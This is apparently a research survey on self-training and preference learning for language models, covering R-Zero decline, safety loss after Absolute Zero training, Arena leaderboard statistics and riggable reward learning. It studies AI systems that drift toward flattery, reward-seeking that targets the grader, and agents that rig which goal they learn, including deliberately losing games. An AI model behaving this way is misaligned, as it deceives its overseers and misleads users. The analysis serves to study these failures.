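In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Common warning signs, including reward variance and text diversity, did not reveal the decline.

Their alternative is to fit a small language model to the questions and answers of one round, then measure how badly it predicts those of the next. Let $\ell(D)$ be that small model's average prediction error per word fragment on data $D$. The "learnable information gain" of round $t$ is

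$$C_t = \ell(D_t) - \ell(D_{t-1}).$$

If the small model fits the previous round exactly, $\ell(D_{t-1})$ is that round's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its text is. The first term is the new round's entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one. So

$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(D_t \,\|\, D_{t-1}) + H(D_t) - H(D_{t-1}).$$

In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In six self-training methods, the gain fell below 10% of its initial value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule and 47.1% for the best checkpoint of each run.

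The paper describes a gain of zero as the value for two rounds with identical content, but the formula can also give zero when the content differs. If one round's questions are half algebra and half geometry and the next round's are 90% algebra, the divergence is 0.37 and the entropy falls by 0.37, so the gain is zero even though the questions have narrowed a great deal. This hardly matters for a stopping rule, since narrowing is also a reason to stop. A more serious weakness is that the score can be too high, because nonsense is also hard to predict and would look like new information.

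The model's correct solutions became less varied as its accuracy declined. Between rounds 4 and 15, the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem in eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt fell from 75% to 56%. If the model had only become less consistent, eight attempts would have recovered more of the lost accuracy.

### Narrowing is not the same as model collapse

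Model collapse is the loss of rare forms and variety when models train on text that earlier models generated. It can happen even when models don't choose their own training tasks. Suppose a phrase appears in one of 50,000 passages, and each generation of a model learns from 50,000 passages that the previous generation wrote. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the phrase has a 37% chance of being missing from the next sample by luck. By the tenth generation, the chance that it has disappeared for good is about 84%.

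Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a similar process with two 7-billion-parameter models. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 text continuations, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on all of them, a random 70%, or the 70% that another model scored highest for usefulness in tasks such as answering questions. Without a filter, a measure of how systematically sentence form follows meaning rose to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Only the quality filter sustained it. The random filter discarded the same amount of text, so the difference must come from which text remained.

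Rewards can also narrow the range of tasks a proposer writes. A proposer that earns rewards only for algebra tasks will stop writing geometry tasks, even if a mathematician checks every answer and the solver never imitates generated text. Larger samples would slow the loss of rare phrases, but they would not restore the geometry tasks.

R-Zero is exposed to both problems because it chooses its own questions and trains on its Solver's majority answers. Either problem, or both, could have caused the decline that Wang and colleagues measured. Researchers could separate the two with two further runs, one using fixed human questions and the model's majority answers, and the other using the model's questions and independently checked answers.

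### Safety after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether self-training also weakens safety. They compared four published Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models those four were trained from. The first three columns give the percentage of harmful requests that received a safe response, and the last gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused. The number of requests in each test is in brackets.

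| Starting model | HarmBench (400) | HEx-PHI (300) | SALAD-Bench (21,300) | RedCode-Gen (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

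Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The 4.5-point fall on HarmBench, for example, has a standard error of about 3.4 points if the two sets of responses are independent. But all 14 scores fell, and SALAD-Bench is large enough that its falls of 6 to 9 points are convincing. The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 malicious requests to refusing one.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which learns to use a computer through tasks that a curriculum generator adapts to its abilities. On 140 tasks involving risks such as phishing websites, the share in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after this training. AgentGen, based on a 70-billion-parameter model, also became less safe after training on environments and tasks that a language model generated.

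These comparisons show that safety fell during self-training, but not that the choice of tasks caused the drop. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour even when the examples are harmless, and they found no explicitly harmful content in the self-generated data. A model trained thousands of times to answer coding questions, and never to refuse, might become less likely to refuse regardless of who wrote the questions.

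A better experiment would start from one model and train three copies for the same number of steps. The first would learn to choose its own tasks, the second would receive random tasks from a frozen copy of the original proposer, and the third would receive fixed human-written tasks. Suppose the safety score began at 64 and fell to 59, 60 and 61 respectively. Of the five points the first copy lost, three would come from training on coding tasks at all, one from using generated rather than human-written tasks, and one from learning which tasks to write.

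Yu and colleagues' untrained Challenger resembles the second of these runs, and Pu and colleagues isolated the effect of the filter, but both studies measured accuracy rather than safety. Until someone makes the same comparison for safety, Shao and colleagues' results are good evidence for retesting a model after self-training but weak evidence about self-selection in particular. Additional safety training brought the smaller base model from 59.5% back to 62.75%, still slightly below its original 64%.

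### When practice distorts beliefs about chance

The effects of selection are clearer in reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, because researchers can compare a chosen curriculum with random tasks. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) studies curricula that change how often chance events occur in training. The paper uses the term "curriculum-induced covariate shift" for the resulting mismatch between training and deployment.

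The main example is a self-driving car learning to handle black ice, which it cannot see. Practising on icy roads is useful, but a car that meets ice on half of its practice roads may learn to treat ice as common and drive too slowly in fair weather. Suppose 5% of real roads are icy, and some cue, such as frost on the verge, is four times as likely on an icy road as on an ice-free one. When the cue is present, the chance of ice is about 17%. If half of the practice roads were icy, the car would learn to act as though the chance were 80%.

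The shift does no harm if the agent can detect which situation it is in, for example by seeing the ice. It was also harmless for the earlier model that could distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

In one experiment, an agent crosses several rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time, and the reward for a correct choice is 3 for the apple and 10 for the banana. Always choosing the apple earns 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 3. If a curriculum made the apple correct in 80% of practice rounds, the apple would earn 2.4 and the banana 2, so the agent would learn the wrong choice. The curriculum in the experiment kept changing which fruit was correct, and its agent did worse than one trained on random tasks. The best agent came from a curriculum that chose the rooms but left the correct fruit to chance.

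The simplest correction is to leave chance events alone, but the car would then get little practice on ice. Jiang and colleagues let the curriculum choose the road and change only what the car learns from it. At each moment, a second simulator copies the car's position and speed, redraws the ice from its true distribution given everything the car has experienced so far, and calculates the result of the car's next action. The car learns from this simulated result, so it still gets into the difficult situations that icy roads produce but learns realistic odds for what comes next.

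They tested this on Formula 1 tracks, with ten training runs per method. In the realistic case, ice covers about 6% of the track on average. Higher scores are better:

| Ice on the track | Random tracks | Curriculum | Curriculum, ice left to chance | Corrected curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
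| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

The uncorrected curriculum preferred tracks with little ice, although the example would suggest it would choose too much. It selected tracks where the agent seemed to be missing the most reward, and easy tracks have more reward to miss. Unlike weighting, whose effect can fade in deep networks, the correction changes the outcomes themselves. But it requires knowledge of the true odds, a simulator that can return to an exact state, and a curriculum that never rules out a condition entirely.

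The same distortion could arise in a language model. Suppose 90% of people who ask for an "average" want the mean and 10% want the median, but none of them say which. A solver that gives the mean 80% of the time succeeds on 80% of the first type of request and 20% of the second. Under Absolute Zero's reward, a proposer would earn 0.2 for the first type and 0.8 for the second. If it multiplied their true frequencies by these rewards, the median's share would rise from 10% to 31%, and the solver would learn to give the median too often. Weighting by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate, would leave the share at 10%, since both types would get a weight of 0.16. Correcting such a shift requires knowing what real users mean, which the model cannot learn by writing more tasks.

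### How variety affects which traits spread

Training can also spread habits that nobody rewarded directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this. In a simplified form, where an answer's share grows in proportion to its reward $w$, the average level of a trait $z$ changes in one round by

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

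Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The average reward is 0.51 and the covariance between flattery and reward is 0.009, so flattery rises by 1.8 points to 11.8%. It spreads even if it doesn't help those answers succeed. In the paper's toy model, a trait that the reward ignored rose when it was correlated with good answers and fell when the correlation was negative. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

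The choice of tasks can therefore change a model's habits by changing these correlations. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a way of measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it in experiments across different training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* offers the hypothesis that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and does that. In the toy model behind the hypothesis, reward-seeking can become dominant if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

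Training in many environments can favour reward-seeking over habits that help in only one. Suppose a specialised habit grows by a factor of 1.2 each time the model trains in its environment, while reward-seeking grows by a factor of 1.1 in every environment. After 100 rounds in a single environment, the specialised habit has grown by a factor of about 80 million and reward-seeking by a factor of about 14,000. If the 100 rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, each specialised habit gets ten rounds and grows about sixfold, but reward-seeking still grows by a factor of about 14,000. Reward-seeking would then overtake the specialised habits even if it had started out 1,000 times rarer.

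Real problem-solving skills also work in many environments, so variety should favour them. Adding varied human tasks, as R-Few does, could therefore both prevent narrowing and strengthen reward-seeking. If the tests used the same kind of grader as the training, a developer could not tell from higher test scores which had happened.

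## Preference estimates when the system chooses the comparisons

A common way to teach an AI system what people want is to show them two answers and ask which is better. The system often picks the pair, favouring pairs that it predicts will be most informative. In this setting it selects pairs only for the information they provide, unlike an agent that has a stake in which answer people prefer.

### The Bradley-Terry model

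Most such systems rely on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option $i$ a score $s_i$ and predicts people's choices from the differences between scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each win half the time, and an option that scores 1 point higher than another beats it 73% of the time. Suppose people compare each pair of three answers 100 times. A beats B 75 times, B beats C 60 times and A beats C 70 times. The fitted scores are the ones that make these results most probable. With those scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which is 145 for A, 85 for B and 70 for C. The fitted scores are 0.65 for A, −0.22 for B and −0.43 for C.

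| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 70.4% |
| B over C | 60% | 55.4% |
| A over C | 70% | 74.6% |

The totals match, but each pair is off by almost five percentage points, because the gaps between scores have to add up. From the first two pairs alone, the model would predict that A beats C 82% of the time.

A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network, which computes a score $r(x,y)$ for any answer $y$ to any prompt $x$. If people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, training lowers the loss

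$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}\big),$$

which is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. The developer then trains a language model to write answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate network. Its score for an answer depends on how much likelier the model is to write that answer than a fixed reference model is.

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the comparisons link all the options, the choice of pairs affects only the precision of the scores, but it can change the ranking if the model is wrong.

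### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The fitted ranking then depends entirely on which pairs people compare:

| Comparisons | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally | Three-way tie | | |
| C against A left out | A, B, C | A beats C 84% | 30% |
| A against B left out | B, C, A | B beats A 84% | 30% |
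| B against C left out | C, A, B | C beats B 84% | 30% |

More data would not help, since each fit already matches the observed pairs perfectly. Undersampling a pair can have the same effect as omitting it. If C against A makes up 10% of the comparisons and the other two pairs 45% each, the fitted order is still A, B, C. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, using players who each always choose rock, paper or scissors. If rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, the model ranks rock first.

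*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that cycles can arise when options have several qualities and different qualities decide different comparisons. Cycles can also arise in a group whose members are each consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

The ranking can be misleading even without a cycle. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) shows that small departures from the model can put two options in the opposite order from their average win rates, even if every pair is compared.

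Inverse-probability weighting restores the tie in the 45/45/10 case by giving each pair equal influence, but that is also a choice that affects the ranking. If an exact copy of C is added to the cycle and people compare all six pairs equally often, B wins 57% of its comparisons, C and its copy 50% each, and A 43%. B now ranks first because it beats C, and C counts twice.

### When people differ

The people who answer most often have the most influence on the average. Suppose 70% of users prefer concise answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, and everyone picks their preferred kind 80% of the time. If all users are asked equally often, concise answers win 62% of comparisons. If the system instead selects users whose choices it cannot yet predict, it might put 60% of its questions to the minority. Concise answers would then win only 44% of comparisons, and the system would learn to write detailed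 ones.

Weighting each group by its true share of users brings the figure back to 62%, but this requires knowing which group each person belongs to. A single corrected reward would still favour concise answers for everyone, so the reward must depend on the user to serve both groups.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The platform chooses which models to compare and changes its sampling weights as models are added and removed, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

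Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the original method in *Chatbot Arena*, when the site had about 240,000 votes. Their sampling rule picks each pair of models with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. If two pairs have equally variable results, the rule would pick one with 100 votes about eight times as often as one with 400. The Bradley-Terry fit then weights each vote by the inverse of its pair's selection probability, so that the scores reflect what would happen if all pairs were compared equally often.

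In a simulation, random sampling needed 54% more votes than the adaptive rule to estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision. For the Bradley-Terry scores, which determine the leaderboard, it needed only 5% more. The simulated votes came from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, so the simulation could not show what happens when that model is wrong.

The weights also cannot correct for who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts might not resemble professional use.

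### The Leaderboard Illusion and the reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million votes on 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose. They made three main criticisms:

- **Unequal sampling:** On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest rate for any model from the startup Reka was 3.3%.
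- **Retired models:** The platform had reduced the sampling rate of 205 models to almost zero but officially listed only 47 as retired.
- **Selective reporting:** Some companies tested many private variants and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

Weighting pairs cannot solve the problem raised in the second criticism. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of prompts shifted from one type of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking, because its record covered mostly the old tasks and there were no votes to measure how it would have done on the new ones. The mix of real prompts also shifts. For example, Russian prompts grew from 1% to 15.7% of the total between April 2023 and December 2024.

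Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena to measure the effect of selective reporting. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise. With intervals of about ±21 points, the better of two identical copies would exceed the true score by about 6 points on average.

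The two sides disagree more about how large the effect is with many variants. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulation's arbitrary spread between variants determined these numbers, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's lower figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real because the company has found a better model.

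Arena also argued that the inflation disappears as fresh votes arrive. If the old votes stay in the calculation, the inflation shrinks gradually. For example, adding 3,000 fresh votes to the original 3,000 would only halve an 11-point error.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many variants a company would need to have tested for its result to be undermined, which helps readers who don't know the actual number. The threshold depends on how similar the variants are, since near-copies offer fewer chances of a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related variants inflate the best result as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. On a different leaderboard, which uses fixed test questions, they found that 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked model lacked statistical support even before accounting for hidden variants.

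### What Arena does now

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear in July 2025. Confidence intervals became wider and more models tied. Since September 2025, Arena has put a "preliminary" tag on any model that its developer tested anonymously before release, until the model collects enough fresh votes.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, commits it to publishing a list of retired models but still lets companies test several private variants. Arena typically gives public models equal chances of selection, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience. Under an April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), these adjustments could include showing new and leading models more often.

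The policy also goes too far in stating that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. Reweighting cannot replace missing data, such as comparisons between two models that were never paired or a retired model's results on new prompts. Weighting by observed frequency instead of selection probability may also fail to remove the small bias from adaptive sampling, though that bias should matter little while sampling stays close to uniform.

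Weighting also increases the influence of votes on rarely compared pairs of models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that, even without weighting, removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first. In both votes, a leading version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model. Such upsets affect the scores most, and weighting increases their effect if strong and weak models are seldom compared.

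The rankings remain uncertain. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that the model in first place on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29.

### Choosing questions for a reward model

A leaderboard compares a few hundred models, but a reward model has to score any answer to any prompt, so its developers have more reason to choose their questions carefully. A standard rule, which *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses for robots, is to ask the question with the highest mutual information. Mutual information here is the uncertainty about the person's choice minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the true reward.

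Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. For one pair of answers, the first function gives A a 90% chance of winning and the second gives it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, so the outcome has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the reward function would reduce that to 0.47 bits, so the comparison is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about which function is right. If both functions gave A a 50% chance, the comparison would provide no information. A disagreement method passes over an ambiguous scan for the same reason.

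In practice, the benefit of choosing questions depends on how well the system estimates its own uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested five ways of estimating it, comparing how accurately the system predicted preferences with chosen and with random questions. Choosing questions clearly helped with three of them, including an ensemble of separately trained networks. It did not help with estimates based on dropout, and it only matched random questions with the paper's own method.

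Active selection of comparisons has so far helped language models less. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained with online DPO, in which the current model writes the answers to be compared. AI judges supplied the preferences. The active selection rule gave no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random and took about 20 times as long per round.

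Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When Gemma-2B was trained on random pairs to avoid harmful answers, its average score on general ability tests fell by about 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge. The runs differed widely, and some collapsed. With active selection, the average score hardly changed. In the same task with GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection preserved more ability across the models, but the judge more often preferred answers from models trained on random pairs.

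The experiment is weaker evidence against choosing uncertain comparisons than the paper's title suggests. The rule first selected prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then picked the pairs whose implied scores differed most, which are the pairs where the model already predicts a clear winner. *CoAct* (2026) describes a common alternative that instead picks pairs whose winner is least certain. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule.

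### When the model writes the answers

In online preference training, the system chooses comparisons from answers the current language model has written, so the reward model learns most about the kinds of answer the language model already gives.

The system's errors then behave like those of a greedy learner. It shows people more of a style it overrates, and their choices lower that style's score. A style it underrates disappears from the comparisons, so people's choices can't correct its score.

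Suppose a model writes 99% of its answers in a familiar style and 1% in a new style that people prefer 60% of the time. Of 1,000 comparisons between two of its answers, about 20 will compare the two styles. The new style has a 13% chance of winning fewer than half of these. If training then reduces the new style's share to 0.1%, only about two of the next 1,000 comparisons could correct the mistake. Positivity still holds because such comparisons remain possible, but correcting for their rarity would require very large weights.

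A poor judge can rate a model as improved when its general ability has declined. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, some models trained with a weak judge beat their starting versions in over 90% of comparisons scored by that judge, while their scores on general ability tests fell by more than 10 points. Neither random nor active selection of comparisons can prevent this, because the judge's labels are wrong.

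A developer can widen the coverage by taking some answers from other sources, such as other models or human writers. If 10% of comparisons included one answer from a source that used the new style 30% of the time, about 30 comparisons in every 1,000 would include the new style. That number would not fall as the language model changed.

### Weights, random comparisons and richer models

Weighting works best when a fixed list of options is compared repeatedly. Sargent and colleagues combine it with an AI judge, which predicts the human preference for every pair on a large set of prompts. Weighted human votes then correct the judge's errors, as in the augmented estimator for bandits. The resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, in which case they are intervals for the model's best-fitting scores when all pairs count equally. In simulations,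 this method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53%. The platform has to keep choosing some pairs at random unless the judge is perfect.

The theory applies to a small, fixed set of scores and does not give valid intervals for the output of a large neural reward model. Weighting the comparisons may also have little effect on such a network if it fits every comparison in its training data.

Richer preference models can represent cycles. Spearing and colleagues add a term for each pair:

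$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j+\theta_{ij})}}.$$

In the 70% cycle, all three scores are equal and each $\theta$ is 0.85 in the winner's favour. With 50 options, a separate $\theta$ for each pair would mean estimating 1,225 of them, so Spearing and colleagues group pairs that behave alike. Their model predicted baseball results better than Bradley-Terry in all nine seasons they studied. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) instead assumes that a few hidden factors explain all the pairs. Arena has added terms to correct for bias in the votes. In May 2026 it began counting some votes from ordinary chats. It had found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so its fit now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

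Even a richer model can't detect a cycle if nobody compares C with A, because the other two results fit an ordinary ranking perfectly. Suppose a system collects 3,000 comparisons and chooses 10% of them at random from the three pairs, while the rest never compare C with A. An unweighted Bradley-Terry fit would predict that A beats C about 80% of the time, but A would win only about 30 of the 100 random comparisons between them. From this mismatch, the developer would know that the model was wrong and could reweight the data or add a cyclic term.

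Random comparisons can also test a neural reward model that has no valid intervals. If the developer keeps 1,000 of them out of training, the developer can estimate the share of human choices that the reward model predicts correctly to within about three percentage points. The estimate applies to the prompts, people and answers in that sample, so the developer needs a new sample whenever training changes what the language model writes.

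## When the system can steer which preferences it learns

When an agent is rewarded for satisfying the preferences it is learning, it earns more reward if the evidence points to preferences that are easy to satisfy, whether or not people hold them. A system that picks comparisons only for the information they provide has no such incentive.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the goal is banking, but only 1 if it is medicine. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it will ask the mother to maximize its reward. Her answer settles the goal, although the child already knew what she would say.

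### Three kinds of reward-learning process

A reward-learning process is a rule that turns what an agent has observed into beliefs about which reward function it should pursue. Let $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ be the probability that process $\rho$ gives to reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest value

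$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h),$$

where $\xi$ stands for its initial beliefs about the environment. The history affects both how well the agent does under each reward function and which reward function counts. An agent can therefore increase this value by getting better at a goal or by ending up with a different goal.

Let $e(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h$. Armstrong and colleagues define three terms:

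- A process is unriggable if, from any point in an episode, the expected final value of $e(h)$ is the same for every policy.
- It is riggable if the choice of policy can change that expected value.
- It is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, so that beliefs about the goal follow from beliefs about the environment:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

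Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not true. The child's rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's beliefs | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
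| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the first row, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world that the child can learn by asking either parent. There is no such fact in the second row. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is correct, so banking must be correct in every world where she would say it, including this one. By the same argument, medicine must also be correct in this world because the father would say "doctor", which is a contradiction. The correct goal therefore depends on which parent the child asks.

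The process is unriggable whenever the chance that only the mother favours banking equals the chance that only the father does. Otherwise, it is worth more to ask the parent who is more likely to be the only one favouring banking, by 9 times the difference between the two probabilities. If there is a 30% chance that only the mother favours banking and a 20% chance that only the father does, asking the mother is worth 0.9 more than asking the father.

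*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that extra information, such as a parent's diary, will usually upset this balance. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the child can read the mother's diary before deciding whom to ask. If she favours banking, the child can ask her, and if she doesn't, it can ask the father. This raises the chance of hearing "banker" from 50% to 75% and the expected reward from 5.5 to 7.75. If the parents always agree, reading the diary gives the child no such advantage.

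### The martingale property and its limits

For an unriggable process, $e(h)$ also has a definite value partway through an episode. Whatever action $a$ the agent takes next, the expected value after the next observation $o$ equals the current value:

$$e(h) = \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, e(hao).$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The child's belief in banking may jump from 50% to 100% or 0% after an answer, but the average must stay at 50% whichever parent the child asks. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs about facts behave this way too, because someone who expects new evidence to make them more confident should already be more confident.

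Unriggability restricts only the average goal, so an agent can still change which goal it has in which situation. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. The chance of ending up with the reward for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But after swapping, the agent can earn its reward by losing on purpose. If it normally wins half its games and can deliberately lose nearly all of them, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to almost 1.

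Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, given a rich enough set of environments. However, the equivalent process may produce very odd goals. For the second row of the table, one version sets the goal to $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$ if both parents favour banking, where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banking and medical reward functions. This goal penalizes success in medicine, which no parent would want. If the parents disagree, the goal is an even mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$. A child who hears "banker" from one parent cannot tell these cases apart, and the two goals average to exactly $R_B$.

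### Losing under every goal

Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point under either goal, and that she will again say "banker" and the father "doctor".

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the goal is banking | 9 | 10 |
| Reward if the goal is medicine | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both goals. But asking the mother makes banking the goal and earns 9 points, while asking the father makes medicine the goal and earns 1, so the child asks the mother. It would do so as long as the penalty for asking her was below 9 points. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because another policy is sure to do better under every goal the process could select.

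An agent that maximizes its value with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate goal. All its policies lead to the same goal on average, so the policy that is certain to do better also has a higher value.

The main theorem extends this by showing that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others, preserving weighted averages and leaving the rest of the learning rule unchanged. The proof finds the last point at which the agent can change its expected goal, then constructs rewards with the same pattern as the table.

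The theorem does not imply that every riggable agent makes such a sacrifice. Without the 1-point penalty, the child loses nothing under either goal by asking the mother. But with a riggable learning rule, whether the agent avoids the sacrifice depends on the particular rewards. A developer could rescale the rewards so that both careers earn 10, which would remove the child's motive. In a realistic task, however, the developer would have to know in advance how well the agent could do at each goal.

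### Pointless questions and missing questions

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with agents that learn by trial and error on a grid of 12 squares. The money, worth 10 to a banker, is one step north of the starting square, and the stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines whether it has the banker's goal or the doctor's. Until then, its goal is an even mixture of the two.

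The experiment treats the mother's opinion as correct. It compares an ordinary agent with a corrected one, which pursues whatever goal the mother would name if asked.

| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent does | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Corrected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
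| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but the answer is unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent can predict the mother's answer, but the rule doesn't count the answer until the agent hears it. The agent therefore takes five steps to collect money that was one step away. Going straight to the money would have been better under both goals.

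In the second case, asking either parent would commit the agent to the goal worth only 1. If it asks neither, it still counts the money at half value, which gives $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. The correct goal is medicine, so the true value of this choice is $-0.1$, the cost of one step.

In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then pursues the wrong goal and earns −0.3. The true average is

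$$\frac{9.7 + 0.7 - 0.3 - 0.3}{4} = 2.45.$$

The first two failures come from a rule that ignores predictable answers until the agent hears them. An agent with ordinary Bayesian beliefs about the mother's opinion would make neither mistake. The third failure would be harder to notice. The ordinary agent reports a value of 5.2 and the corrected one only 5.0, so a developer who compared them by their own rewards would pick the ordinary agent, even though it is worse.

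### Asking what would have happened

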